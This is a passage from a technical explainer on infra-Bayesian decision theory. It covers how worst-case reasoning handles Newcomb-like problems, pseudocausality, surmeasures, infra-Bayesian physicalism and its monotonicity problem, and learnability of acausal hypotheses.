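The counterfactual mugging failed the earlier test because of a single shared history, in which the coin lands tails and the agent receives $10,000. But the coin lands heads half of the time, and then an agent with one policy pays while an agent with the other refuses. Neither policy's distribution is compatible with the other policy, so the problem satisfies pseudocausality.

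XOR blackmail meets the condition for a similar reason. The agent may receive a letter under either policy, and the two policies differ in how the agent responds to it.

In the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, an agent that always takes both boxes is certain to see an empty large box, take both and receive $1,000. That history is also compatible with the policy "one box if full, both if empty". Pseudocausality therefore requires the hypothesis to allow the same result under that policy, but the hypothesis rules it out because the predictor would have filled the box. A second violation involves an agent that takes both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. This agent leaves with nothing, and that outcome is compatible with "always one box", a policy that earns $1,000,000.

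Adding the missing distributions would make the hypothesis meet the condition, but the policy "one box if full, both if empty" would then again have a worst case of $1,000, as in the table.

### A predictor that considers the empty box

A small change to the rule makes the problem harmless. Suppose the predictor leaves the large box empty exactly when the agent would take both boxes on seeing it *empty*, and fills it otherwise. The best policy is now to take one box if it is empty and both if it is full. The predictor then fills the box, and the agent takes $1,001,000. With a contradiction payoff of $1,001,000, the worst cases are:

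| Agent's policy | Murphy's worst assumption | Worst case | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| always one box | the true policy | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| one box if full, both if empty | the true policy | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| both if full, one box if empty | the true policy | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| always both | the true policy | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If Murphy falsely assumes that the agent would take both boxes on seeing that one is empty, the predictor leaves that box empty. The agent then sees the empty box, takes only that box and contradicts the assumption. Murphy therefore cannot cause the bad prediction without giving the agent a chance to refute it.

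Strictly speaking, this problem also violates the condition that Appel and Kosoy state. An agent that always takes one box finds a full box and gets $1,000,000. This outcome is compatible with the policy "one box if full, both if empty", but that policy leads to an empty box and $1,000. The violation is harmless because the outcome that the condition would add is better than the true one, so Murphy would not choose it.

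Gelb uses a weaker condition under the same name, which ignores harmless violations of this kind. It requires that there be an optimal policy π* such that

**every policy π whose possible histories are all compatible with π* is optimal too.**

This condition takes the payoffs into account and excludes only the cases in which a bad policy can be mistaken for the best one. It holds in the variant with the empty box, because every policy except the best one leads to an act that the best one would not prescribe. The original problem has two optimal policies, and for each there is a bad policy whose only possible history is compatible with that optimal policy, so the condition fails.

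### Which losses the agent will accept

In both versions of the problem, the best policy requires the agent to give up $1,000 in some situation. In the variant, the agent gives up the money when the large box is empty, and as a result it never faces an empty box. In the original, it gives up the money when the large box is full, and as a result it faces a full box. Appel and Kosoy generalize that the method works with a perfect predictor when the agent has to accept a local loss to make a bad situation impossible, but fails when the loss is needed to make a good situation possible.

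The two cases differ in what happens after a false prediction. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to avoid the loss, the bad situation arises and the agent can prove the prediction wrong. But if the predictor wrongly expects the agent to spoil a good situation, that situation never arises, so the agent has no chance to prove the prediction wrong.

The worst-case method fails for Parfit's hitchhiker if the driver is never wrong about whether she will pay him $1,000. If Murphy assumes that she would refuse, the driver leaves her in the desert, and she loses the equivalent of $1,000,000 whatever her policy for the city. Paying and refusing therefore have the same worst case, although paying is really worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000. A borrower has the same problem with a lender who refuses exactly the people who would default, because someone who never gets a loan cannot repay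 one.

The rule is a good guide but does not replace the exact condition. Paying in the counterfactual mugging is a local loss that makes a good outcome possible, the $10,000 on tails, yet the method handles it because the mugger asks for money on heads whatever he has predicted. The exact condition for the method to work is that a harmful misprediction leaves the agent some chance of entering the situation the predictor was wrong about.

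### A predictor that errs 1% of the time

If the predictor in the transparent problem sometimes errs, every policy leads to a full box some of the time, and the hypothesis becomes pseudocausal. Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time and the contradiction outcome pays $1,001,000, the highest sum in the problem. If Murphy assumes that the agent always takes both, the box is now full with probability 1%.

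An agent that takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty contradicts the assumption in that 1% of cases. Its expected payoff is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent that really does take both boxes every time never contradicts the assumption, but when the predictor errs it finds a full box and takes $1,001,000 in actual money. Its expected payoff is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

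No other assumption gives Murphy a lower result against either policy, so the two policies tie at $11,000. The true ex ante values are $990,010 and $11,000. The error rate gives the agent a chance to refute Murphy, but doing so earns no more than a two-boxer gets from the same luck.

Any contradiction payoff above $1,001,000 breaks the tie. The agent then chooses correctly, though it still undervalues its policy until the payoff is large enough for Murphy to prefer the truth. The necessary payoff M satisfies

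0.01 × M + 0.99 × $1,000 ≥ $990,010,

which gives M ≥ $98,902,000. If the predictor errs only once in a million times, M has to be about a trillion dollars. An infinite payoff works for every error rate above zero, and here it gives the best policy its proper value of $990,010.

The method has some experimental support with imperfect predictors. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes an implemented agent that consistently found the best policy in the ordinary Newcomb's problem as the predictor's accuracy varied. But the agent in that problem always faces the choice that the predictor tried to forecast, so the experiment does not test the difficulty with the full box.

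### Why repetition breaks the tie

Gelb shows that an agent can also do without infinite payoffs if it faces the problem many times. In her model, Murphy can change its assumption from round to round, but each history covers all the rounds. When a contradiction removes probability from some histories, Murphy also loses everything it had gained, or would later have gained, from those histories in other rounds.

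Take the predictor with the 1% error rate again, and suppose that Murphy assumes "always both" in every round. Against the policy "one box if full, both if empty", 1% of the surviving probability disappears each time. After n rounds, 0.99ⁿ of it is left, all on the history in which the agent finds an empty box every time and takes $1,000. Since missing probability counts as the best possible payoff, the average per round is

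$1,001,000 − 0.99ⁿ × $1,000,000.

This is $11,000 for one round and $20,900 for two. An agent that always takes both boxes never contradicts the assumption, so no probability disappears and its average stays at $11,000. Two rounds are therefore enough to break the tie.

Over a long series, Murphy does better by assuming the truth in most rounds and making a false assumption only in some. The table allows for this:

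| Number of rounds | Worst-case average: one box if full, both if empty | Worst-case average: always both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $20,900 | $11,000 |
| 10 | about $97,000 | $11,000 |
| 100 | about $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | about $960,000 | $11,000 |

With 1,000 rounds, Murphy's best plan includes a false assumption in fewer than 100 of them. As the number of rounds grows, the average in the middle column approaches the true value, $990,010.

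Gelb's theorem generalises this to every problem that meets her condition. If the agent values each round at γ times the one before, with γ below 1, then **as γ approaches 1, the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest expected loss in the original problem**, and any family of policies that becomes optimal in the model also becomes optimal in the original problem. The proof bounds the loss Murphy can cause from above and below. Losses run from 0 to 1, and L* is the lowest expected loss in a single round of the original problem.

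1. Murphy can always assume the agent's true policy. The worst-case loss is therefore never below the true expected loss, and so never below L*.
2. Let the agent follow the optimal policy π* from Gelb's condition in every round. Call Murphy's choice in a round harmful if it makes the loss in that round greater than L*.
3. A harmful choice must destroy some probability. If it destroyed none, everything that could happen under the assumed policy would be compatible with π*. By the condition, the assumed policy would then be optimal too, and the loss would be only L*.
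4. Murphy has only finitely many choices that matter, so there is a number α below 1 such that at most a fraction α of the probability survives a harmful choice.
5. After m harmful choices, at most αᵐ of the probability is left, and the total loss cannot exceed αᵐ.
6. The total loss is also at most what it would be if the m harmful rounds came first and each had a loss of 1, while all the others had a loss of L*. The first m rounds carry a share 1 − γᵐ of the total weight, so this adds at most 1 − γᵐ to L*.

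The fifth step makes the loss tiny if m is large, and the sixth step keeps it close to L* if m is small and the agent cares enough about later rounds.

For the predictor with the 1% error rate, α is 0.99, so less than a thousandth of the probability is left after 690 harmful rounds. If γ is 0.999999, the first 690 rounds carry about 0.07% of the total weight, so Murphy can reduce the agent's average by less than $700 a round.

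Step 3 fails when the predictor is perfect. In the original transparent problem, Murphy can assume "always both" in every round without destroying any probability, so the agent will find an empty box however long it plays. Under Gelb's model, an agent with any policy comes to expect an empty box. The theorem is also of little use to an agent that faces its predictor once, or that cares mainly about the next few rounds, because the number of rounds it needs grows as the predictor's mistakes become rarer.

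### Deliberate exploration

If the predictor makes no mistakes, the agent might introduce the uncertainty itself. Appel and Kosoy describe an agent that forms an intention and then tosses a biased coin, which occasionally makes it do the opposite. The predictor knows how the coin will land and takes this into account when filling the box. The agent reaches the contradiction outcome if its *intention* in the situation it faces differs from the one the predictor assumed for that situation.

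Suppose the agent intends to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, while Murphy assumes that the agent always intends to take both. If the coin flip selects normal action, the large box is empty and the agent intends to take both, which is consistent with Murphy's false assumption. If the flip selects exploration, the predictor expects an agent that intends to take both boxes to take only one, so it fills the large box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one, which contradicts Murphy's assumption. Because a contradiction gives the agent an infinite payoff, Murphy must again assume the agent's true policy.

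Random behaviour alone would not achieve this. If the predictor ignored the coin and considered only the agent's intentions, a false assumption would leave the box empty whether or not the agent explored. The agent might do something odd with the empty box, but it could never show what it intended to do with a full one. The experiments work only because they change what the predictor does. They also cost the agent money. If it explores 1% of the time, it can average at most $990,010, nearly $10,000 less than it would get by always taking one box with a predictor that never errs.

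### Infinitesimal probabilities

Appel and Kosoy's other repair changes the mathematics and keeps the decision problem the same. Suppose the contradiction outcome has an infinite payoff, and a series of predictors has error rates that approach zero. Under the false assumption "always both", an agent that would take only one box when it sees a full box has an infinite expected payoff at every error rate above zero, but an expected payoff of only $1,000 at zero. Murphy therefore has to avoid every environment in the series but can use the environment at its limit.

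A surmeasure removes this jump. It consists of a measure (a probability distribution whose total need not be 1) and a label, "possible" or "impossible", for every history that ends in a contradiction. Any such history with positive probability must be labelled "possible", but one with probability zero may be too. Its probability is then treated as an infinitesimal, written 0⁺, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. A 0⁺ chance of an infinite payoff is defined to be infinitely good.

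In the perfect transparent problem, the false assumption then means that with probability 1 the box is empty and the agent collects $1,000, and with probability 0⁺ the box is full and the agent contradicts the prediction. Murphy has to avoid that contradiction, so it assumes the true policy, and one-boxing when the box is full gets its proper value of $1,000,000.

Appel and Kosoy define a distance under which a measure that makes a contradiction possible stays a certain distance away from one that rules it out, however small the contradiction's probability becomes. This distance is greater the earlier the contradiction could occur. The series of ever more accurate predictors then converges to a surmeasure instead of the environment in which the agent is locked out. Surmeasures are exactly the limits that one has to add for every such series to converge. Appel and Kosoy prove that, with surmeasures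 added, one can translate any acausal hypothesis into a set of environments and back, whether or not it is pseudocausal.

This result gives the agent no new information. Somebody has to decide that a contradiction with probability zero is possible, and the only reason to do so is that the original hypothesis specifies how the predictor responds to the policy. Appel and Kosoy point out that anyone who does not insist on using environments can keep the acausal hypothesis as it is and get the same answer.

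### Is it a fault to fail here?

Some critics think the failure reveals a weakness in the whole method. They say the contradiction outcome only rules out the cases in which the predictor is wrong, which one could do by hand, and that the method fails in the transparent problem because it doesn't rule out enough cases.

Crossing out every false assumption by hand would solve the transparent problem, as critics say, but only by returning to a table of what happens under each policy, which is the acausal hypothesis the agent started with. The set of environments is more restrictive than such a table because each environment in it has to respond to what the agent does. The method's failures therefore reflect a real difference between predictors whose mistakes the agent could expose and those whose mistakes it could not.

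Kosoy has leaned towards thinking that agents should not be expected to succeed beyond that boundary, but admits this is debatable. Kosoy would add pseudocausality to the requirements for a fair problem, alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's rule that rewards depend only on what agents would do. Kosoy argues that an agent should discard a hypothesis after observing something impossible under it. An updateless agent may instead have to keep acting on the hypothesis, because its best policy included an instruction for the impossible event.

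A simplified version of one of Kosoy's examples makes this persuasive. Before an ordinary Newcomb problem, a lamp that can turn green or red always turns red. The predictor fills the closed box if and only if the agent would take only that box after a green light. The best policy is to take one box after green and both after red, which earns $1,001,000. But an agent that saw a green light would have excellent evidence that it had misunderstood the set-up, and it is hard to insist that it should still leave $1,000 behind. The method still couldn't handle this problem if the predictor were fallible, because the predictor's mistakes would never make the lamp turn green.

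The argument has less force against the transparent problem. A full box is impossible only for an agent that would take both boxes. An agent that would take one box sees a full box every time, so it can follow the best policy without trusting a hypothesis that its observations have refuted. The same is true of the hitchhiker who would pay, since she reaches the city. Someone who agrees with Kosoy about the lamp can therefore still reasonably want an agent to choose well in these two cases.

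## Can a model of the whole world supply the dependence?

So far, somebody has had to write the dependence on the policy into each hypothesis by hand. A physicist would describe Newcomb's problem from outside, as a room containing boxes, a predictor and an agent, and that description takes no policy as input. In 2021 Alex Appel worked out how to convert such a description into a hypothesis that an agent can use to choose, and how to convert it back.

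### Four kinds of hypothesis

A hypothesis can describe the world from outside or from the agent's side, and it can cover whole histories at once or proceed step by step:

| | Whole histories | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| From outside | a set of distributions over complete histories of the world | a starting state, and a rule that leads from each state to the next |
| From the agent's side | a rule that gives a set of distributions over the agent's histories for each policy | a starting state, and a rule that leads from a state and an action to an observation and the next state |

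The bottom left cell is an acausal hypothesis. The bottom right is the usual form in reinforcement learning.

One gets from steps to whole histories by applying the rule repeatedly. To go from whole histories to steps, one hides the entire future in the starting state, and the rule then reveals it piece by piece.

The dependence on the policy comes from the translation between the two rows. The outside description starts with complete uncertainty about the policy. It allows every policy, assigns no probability to any of them, and specifies the histories each one leads to. To find out what would happen under a policy π, the agent updates on "π was played" and reads the actions and observations from what remains.

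In this update, the agent removes whatever contradicts π, as a Bayesian would, but it does not scale up the rest, and it counts the removed probability as the best possible payoff. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, a distribution that gives π a probability of only 0.2 is worth at least 0.8, so the agent relies mostly on distributions that make π likely.

(Branches that an observation rules out keep their actual payoffs, as before. But an agent that supposes it will pay has no further interest in what refusing would have earned.)

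Appel proves that every hypothesis that meets the theory's basic conditions comes back unchanged if one translates it into an outside description and back.

### What a state of the world has to contain

Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses each correspond to a different idea of what a state of the world is:

| Hypothesis | A state of the world | How the policy makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
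| Causal | a rule that gives an observation after every history and action | its actions go into the rule |
| Pseudocausal | one fixed history | it contradicts some histories |
| Acausal | a fixed history, tagged with a policy compatible with it | it selects the histories that have its tag |

The counterfactual mugging shows how fixed histories produce the contradiction outcome. The outside description contains two distributions, each assigning probability ½ to two histories: "heads, pays $100" and "tails, receives $10,000" in the first, and "heads, refuses" and "tails, receives nothing" in the second.

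Now let the agent suppose that it pays on heads. Both histories in the first distribution are compatible with this, so that distribution is worth $4,950. In the second distribution, "tails, receives nothing" is also compatible, because an agent that would pay on heads does nothing on tails. But "heads, refuses" contradicts the policy and is removed. If the best payoff is $10,000, the second distribution is worth ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,000 = $5,000. Appel and Kosoy's earlier construction gave the same two values, but they had to add the contradiction outcome to each environment, whereas here it follows from updating on the policy.

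The same thing happens step by step. If the destiny is "heads, refuses" and the agent refuses, the destiny continues. If the agent pays, it cannot continue, which again counts as the best payoff. With a rule that responds to actions, every action has some result, so contradictions never arise.

Fixed histories are not enough for the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, because the history "empty, takes both, $1,000" is also compatible with a policy that should lead to a full box. If the history is tagged with the policy "always both", supposing any other policy rules out that history.

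Dropping the tags turns an acausal hypothesis into a pseudocausal one and in effect allows the predictor to be wrong. Appel gives a condition under which this does no harm. Let the contradiction outcome be worth 1 and all other payoffs lie between 0 and x. The values stay the same if, for every two policies π and π′ and every distribution μ that the hypothesis allows under π,

probability under μ of contradicting π′ ≥ x × distance from μ to what the hypothesis allows under π′.

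The distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the predictor in the transparent problem errs 1% of the time, the tightest case has 0.01 on the left and x × 0.99 on the right, so x can be at most 1/99. This is consistent with the contradiction payoff of about $99 million worked out earlier. A misprediction with large effects is harmless only if the agent has a good chance of exposing it or a very large reward for doing so.

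Appel also shows that no choice of states can replace tags, because any well-behaved step-by-step model in which the policy acts only through the agent's actions yields a pseudocausal hypothesis. To get the full acausal dependence, the agent must also update the *starting* state on its policy. This makes sense if the policy is a mathematical fact that was already true at the start and that a predictor could have discovered then.

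### An answer to the cosmic ray problem

An agent that expects to go left, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it, may avoid the right path for no good reason. In Appel's version, a healthy agent gets 0.4 on the left and 0.5 on the right, and a damaged agent gets 0 on either path. The result depends on what the outside description contains:

| Distributions in the set | Value of left | Value of right |
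|---|---|---|
| One: 99.9% left and healthy, 0.1% right and damaged | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| Two: certainly left and healthy; certainly right and damaged | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two: 99.9% left and healthy, 0.1% right and damaged; 99.9% right and healthy, 0.1% left and damaged | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |

An evidential agent with the single distribution in the first row would value going right at 0, so it would go left. The infra-Bayesian agent goes right, but for a bad reason. Almost all of the 0.999 is a reward for doing something improbable, and the agent would go right even if a healthy agent got nothing there.

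The second row describes a world where going right really brings cosmic rays, so the agent should go left. In the third row, the agent is completely uncertain which way it will decide to go, and rays are rare in both cases. Going right is then worth 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005 in the worst case, and the agent goes right for the proper reason.

Appel concludes that an agent should not put a single probability on its own choice. If the agent's set of distributions contains one in which it probably takes an act, it gains little by taking that act just to contradict a prediction. The original chicken rule applies only when the agent can prove that it won't take the act.

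This removes the self-fulfilling prophecy, because the agent no longer estimates an act's value from the rare cases in which it expected to take that act. But someone still has to choose the third row over the second, and the difference between them is whether cosmic rays depend on the decision. The answer also works only if the contradiction payoff is finite. If it is infinite, both paths in the third row look infinitely good, unless one counts the ray as part of the environment, as Appel and Kosoy do with random devices.

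### Finding the agent in the world

This scheme describes the world from outside, but its states still consist of the agent's policies, actions and observations. It assumes that the agent exists, lives forever and never misremembers. A model made of particles or fields would need an extra rule for reading the agent's policy off the state. Appel leaves open how to find such a rule, and what happens in worlds where the agent dies or never existed.

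Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, call such an addition a bridge rule and try to do without it. One of their objections is that an agent that thinks in terms of its own observations treats some odd hypotheses as simpler than it should. For example, "when every pixel of my camera goes black, the laws of nature change" is short to state in terms of pixels but very contrived in terms of physics, and an agent should not doubt physics just because a towel covers its camera.

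Their agent instead identifies itself by its program. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of joint distributions over two things:

- an assignment of outputs to every program on a finite list, which includes the agent's own program on each history it might face
- a state of the physical world, in whatever terms suit the physics.

Most of these assignments are mathematically false. For example, one assignment might give 7 × 9 the value 16. The agent has limited computing power, so it treats them as open possibilities and never has to prove anything about its own output.

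Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem and is completely uncertain about the output of its program. In a physical state where the predictor has run that program, the box is full if the output is "one box" and empty if it is "both". To evaluate one-boxing, the agent keeps only the cases in which the output is "one box", and in all of them the box is full. The dependence arises because the predictor's physical state varies with the program's output. This is also true of a predictor that proved a theorem about the program instead of running it. A gene that affects which program a body runs, but not what that program outputs, stays the same in both cases.

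Modelling the whole world improves on drawing an arrow between the agent and the predictor, since a good physical model of the predictor's machine already implies the link. It also makes the predictor's notation irrelevant, and notation was the difficulty in MacAskill's foreign calculator example. But the hypothesis must still specify that two differently written programs give the same output, or that a proof about one of them is sound. How an agent comes to have these joint beliefs depends on its prior.

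### Which programs does the world run?

The agent's values also depend on which programs the world runs, so the theory needs a definition of "running". Roughly, the world runs a program if something physical depends on its output. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a world in which nothing depends on 7 × 9 would not contain a calculator that had worked out the product, or even 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

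The bridge transform makes this precise. It extends each pair of an assignment and a physical state with the set α of all assignments that the physical facts leave open. The world runs a program if every assignment in α gives that program the same output. The transform allows a set α only if replacing the actual assignment with any other member of α, while keeping the physical state, gives a pair that the original hypothesis allows. With probabilities, the same must hold for every way of swapping assignments, after discarding the cases where the new assignment falls outside α.

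Take one program that outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp. The agent is completely uncertain about the output, and believes that the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. One can split this into two parts:

- With probability 0.6, the lamp is on exactly if the output is 1.
- With probability 0.4, the lamp ignores the output and is on three times out of four.

The probability that the lamp is lit is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 for output 1 and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 for output 0, as required. The world must run the program in the first part, because the lamp reveals the output there, but it need not do so in the second. Kosoy and Appel prove that for a single program with two outputs, the greatest possible probability that the world does not run it is the overlap of the two distributions, here 0.4.

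The definition works only if the agent has infra-Bayesian uncertainty about the output. If a hypothesis contained only one assignment, every program would count as running. A reply under the article gives the example of asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, to which the answer is always yes.

It also allows worlds without the agent. If no part of a world depends on the agent's program, the agent's choice makes no difference there, so the hypothesis describing that world doesn't influence what the agent does. Hypotheses under which the agent probably exists have more influence.

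Kosoy and Appel require the program's output to match the policy only after histories that could be real memories, whereas updateless decision theory holds a policy responsible for every possible input. A history could be a real memory if the world ran the program at each earlier step and the program chose the actions the agent remembers. If somebody builds a copy that remembers pulling the right lever when the program would have pulled the left, the agent ignores what this copy would do next. Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent cannot learn unless it trusts its memory, though they call their definition tentative. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which extends the theory to quantum physics, calls the whole framework "still somewhat tentative".

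For causal hypotheses, Kosoy and Appel prove that a selfish physicalist agent, one that cares only about its own experiences, gives each policy the same value as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent. This equivalence fails for pseudocausal hypotheses. If a mugger simulates the agent losing $100, the world has run the agent's program on that history, so the agent may count the simulated loss as its own. Kosoy and Appel suggest two fixes, which they leave for later work: treating simulations as irrelevant if the predictor switches them off, or giving the agent values that ignore simulations. Their proof therefore does not cover the problems with predictors that made acausal hypotheses necessary.

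### The monotonicity problem

The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but never that it does not. In the lamp example, the probability that the program runs can be anything from 0.6 to 1. Kosoy and Appel wanted this asymmetry because a more detailed description of the world may show that it runs more programs, and this should not contradict the coarser description.

Combined with the worst-case rule, this has the unwelcome result that the agent behaves as if running more programs could never make things worse, which is called the monotonicity principle. Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 10 to a world that runs a certain simulation of a person in pain, and 0 to one that does not. In the worst case, the simulation is already running somewhere in the unexplored details of the world. The agent therefore expects a loss of 10 whatever it does, and has no reason to prevent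 the simulation.

Imagine a selfish agent without memory, whose only possible experiences are of a red room and a green room. Experiencing neither room must be its worst outcome and experiencing both its best, even if one would expect it to hate green rooms. A selfish agent must regard death as the worst possible outcome and can never object to another copy of itself. No world can be worse than nothing at all. Most people disagree, and Kosoy and Appel offer four replies, starting with the one they find most plausible:

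1. Humans are not perfect physicalists, so their values need not fit the principle.
2. The theory is wrong somewhere. One could keep only the cases in which as few programs run as possible, but a more detailed description might then contradict a coarser one, which they expect to interfere with learning.
3. No agent can be sure that death is the end. A preference for death over a terrible life could reflect a belief in some kind of afterlife.
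4. The principle is correct, and people should accept it.

The first reply explains why human values might differ, but doesn't help anyone who wants a theory of agents with human values. The third reply seems strained, because people who expect no afterlife can still think some lives are worse than death.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* argues that the trouble also arises without physicalism. Suppose an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. If the agent assumes the worst about everything unobserved, it assumes that the insides of quarks already contain countless copies of the same torture and none of the ice cream. If each repetition of an identical experience adds less badness than the last, one more torture hardly matters, and the ice cream outweighs it. Kosoy replies that this follows only if the agent's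 hypotheses allow anything at all to be simulated somewhere. The reply is correct, but it means the worst-case rule is safe only with hypotheses that restrict what Murphy may hide.

The 2025 revision, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, imposes such a restriction by replacing the original transform with a "conservative" one, which starts from the cases in which α is as large as possible. A program then runs only to the extent that the hypothesis gives a reason for it to run. The program behind the lamp runs with probability exactly 0.6, and Murphy can no longer suppose that the simulation of the person in pain is running if nothing in the hypothesis depends on it. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the simulation.

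The revision keeps one of the original theory's requirements, that a hypothesis cannot contain a confident belief about a program's output unless the world runs the program. It resembles the repair Kosoy and Appel mentioned in their second reply, so their worry about learning still applies. Kosoy still thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that one is not.

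## Can an agent learn that the world depends on its policy?

Suppose an agent meets the counterfactual mugger every day, always pays on heads, and receives $10,000 on tails. These results fit both a mugger who predicts the agent and a benefactor who gives everyone $10,000 on tails. The two hypotheses differ only in what would happen if the agent had a policy of refusing, which it has never had. Refusing would be worth nothing with the mugger, but with the benefactor it would be worth $5,000 a day on average, $50 more than paying.

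More data of the same kind will not help, because under any single policy, some ordinary environment gives the same probabilities as the acausal hypothesis. Changing behaviour from day to day does not fully solve this problem. A plan to pay on some days and refuse on others is also a single policy, and the results also fit an environment that hands out $10,000 on tails on exactly the paying days. If the agent changes its mind often and irregularly, however, describing that environment takes a long list of dates, whereas describing the predicting mugger takes one short rule. An agent that favours simple hypotheses will therefore come to believe in the mugger.

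The agent also has to keep track of what it *would* have done. On tails it takes no action, so days when it would have paid look the same as days when it would have refused until the money arrives or doesn't. It could write down each morning whether it would pay that day. The note is an action, so an ordinary environment can represent a payout that depends on it. But the mugger responds to the agent's policy, so this environment predicts the wrong payout if the agent writes "pay" but intends to refuse.

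### How far ahead a predictor may look

Experiments of this kind work only if the predictor responds to them within a limited time. Appel and Kosoy's continuity condition, which they need to prove that a best policy exists, also guarantees this. It requires the set of distributions over histories that a hypothesis allows to change continuously with the policy. The distance between two policies is γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1 and t is the length of the shortest history after which the policies act differently, so policies that first differ in the distant future are close together. Two distributions are close if they differ only slightly or only at late times. The distance between two sets of distributions is the furthest one has to go from a member of either set to reach the other set.

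Since the agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step, continuity implies a uniform bound. For every tolerance ε there is a number n such that any two policies that agree for the first n steps lead to sets within ε of each other.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box if the agent will one-box in this round and the next 99. A change of policy in round 1,000,000 affects no box before round 999,901, so the condition holds. An agent can discover this rule by one-boxing for 200 rounds and then taking both boxes. During those 200 rounds it finds 101 full boxes followed by 99 empty ones. A predictor that looked only at past behaviour could produce this pattern only by luck, because the boxes become empty while the agent is still one-boxing. If the agent repeats the experiment with runs of different lengths, it finds 99 empty boxes at the end of each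 run.

A predictor that rewards only agents who will one-box forever violates the condition, because two-boxing once in round 1,000,000 empties the box in round 1. No finite experiment could reveal this rule. An agent that has one-boxed a million times and found nothing cannot tell whether the box is always empty or whether it will two-box one day.

### Regret and learnability

Even if continuity holds, an agent may be unable to experiment without risking a permanent loss. Suppose one predictor fills the box in every later round if the agent takes one box in round 1, and otherwise never fills it. A second predictor does the reverse. Both look only at the first round, so both satisfy continuity. But whatever the agent does in round 1, one of the two hypotheses implies that it will miss out on $1,000,000 in every later round.

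Appel and Kosoy define learning in a way that takes such traps into account. Let rₙ be the reward in round n, and let the agent's payoff be

U = (1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The closer γ is to 1, the more the agent cares about later rounds. The regret of a policy π on a hypothesis H is the value it gives up by not having known H from the start:

R(π, H) = max over π′ of V_H(π′) − V_H(π),

where V_H is the worst-case expected payoff under H. A family of hypotheses is **learnable** if one can choose a policy for each γ so that, for every hypothesis in the family, the regret approaches zero as γ approaches 1. The choice of policy may depend on γ but not on which hypothesis is true. (Gelb's theorem on repeated problems concerns the same limit.)

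The two predictors that decide everything in round 1 are not learnable. By contrast, consider an agent that meets the same person every day and has three hypotheses: an honest mugger, a benefactor, and a fraud who always announces heads. It can proceed as follows:

1. Pay on heads until the first tails. If n days pass without one, refuse from then on.
2. After the first tails, refuse until the next tails.
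3. If that second tails brings $10,000, keep refusing. If it brings nothing, pay from then on.

If the person is a fraud, the agent loses $100n. With an honest mugger, the second step takes two days on average and costs the agent about $9,900 compared with paying. Each of these losses happens only once, so it matters less as γ approaches 1. There is also a 1 in 2ⁿ chance that an honest mugger tosses n heads in a row and the agent wrongly stops paying forever. With n = 20, the chance is about one in a million, an expected loss of roughly half a cent a day. To bring the regret to zero, n has to grow as γ approaches 1, but slowly enough that the first n days carry almost no weight.

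Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent does not need a special plan like this one. If a family is learnable, any agent that gives each hypothesis a positive weight and picks the policy with the best weighted value will learn it. For a countable family, this is because the agent's policy has at least as high a weighted value as the plan that learns, so its weighted regret is no larger. The plan's weighted regret approaches zero, and no regret is negative, so the agent's regret on each hypothesis also approaches zero.

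The guarantee holds even if no hypothesis on the list describes the world completely. If the true world satisfies one of the learnable hypotheses, the agent's payoff in the limit is at least the worst-case value it could have secured by knowing that hypothesis in advance. However, the theorem does not identify a broad family of acausal hypotheses that is learnable, and traps like the one in round 1 show that some families are not.

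### Learning the values of actions

Most learning programs do not compare policies in this way. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that estimate the value of each action from experience and gradually favour the actions with the highest estimates. One of its examples is a self-driving car that drives carefully or aggressively on randomly chosen days. Other drivers do not know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving may well look better. If the manufacturer then makes every car careful, drivers learn that these cars give way and start to cut in front of them. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety gain disappears.

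They model such cases as Newcomb-like decision processes. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the action. In a Newcomb-like decision process, they may also depend on the policy π, which gives a probability for each action in each state. The value q(a | s, π) is the expected payoff of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, in a world that responds to π throughout. A policy π is ratifiable if, in every state, each action it takes with positive probability has the highest q of any available action.

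Their main theorem is that **if such a program settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable** in every state the program keeps visiting. The theorem assumes that the program's estimates become accurate once its policy settles, and that in the limit it takes only the actions with the highest estimates. If the limiting policy were not ratifiable, some other action would have a higher value than one the policy takes. The estimates would eventually reflect this, and the program would move away from the policy.

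In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds 10 units or nothing and the open box holds 5. The predictor knows only the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the closed box with that same probability. The values are then

- closed box only: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5.

The average payoff of the policy is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | Value of one box | Value of both | Average payoff |
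|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| ½ | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

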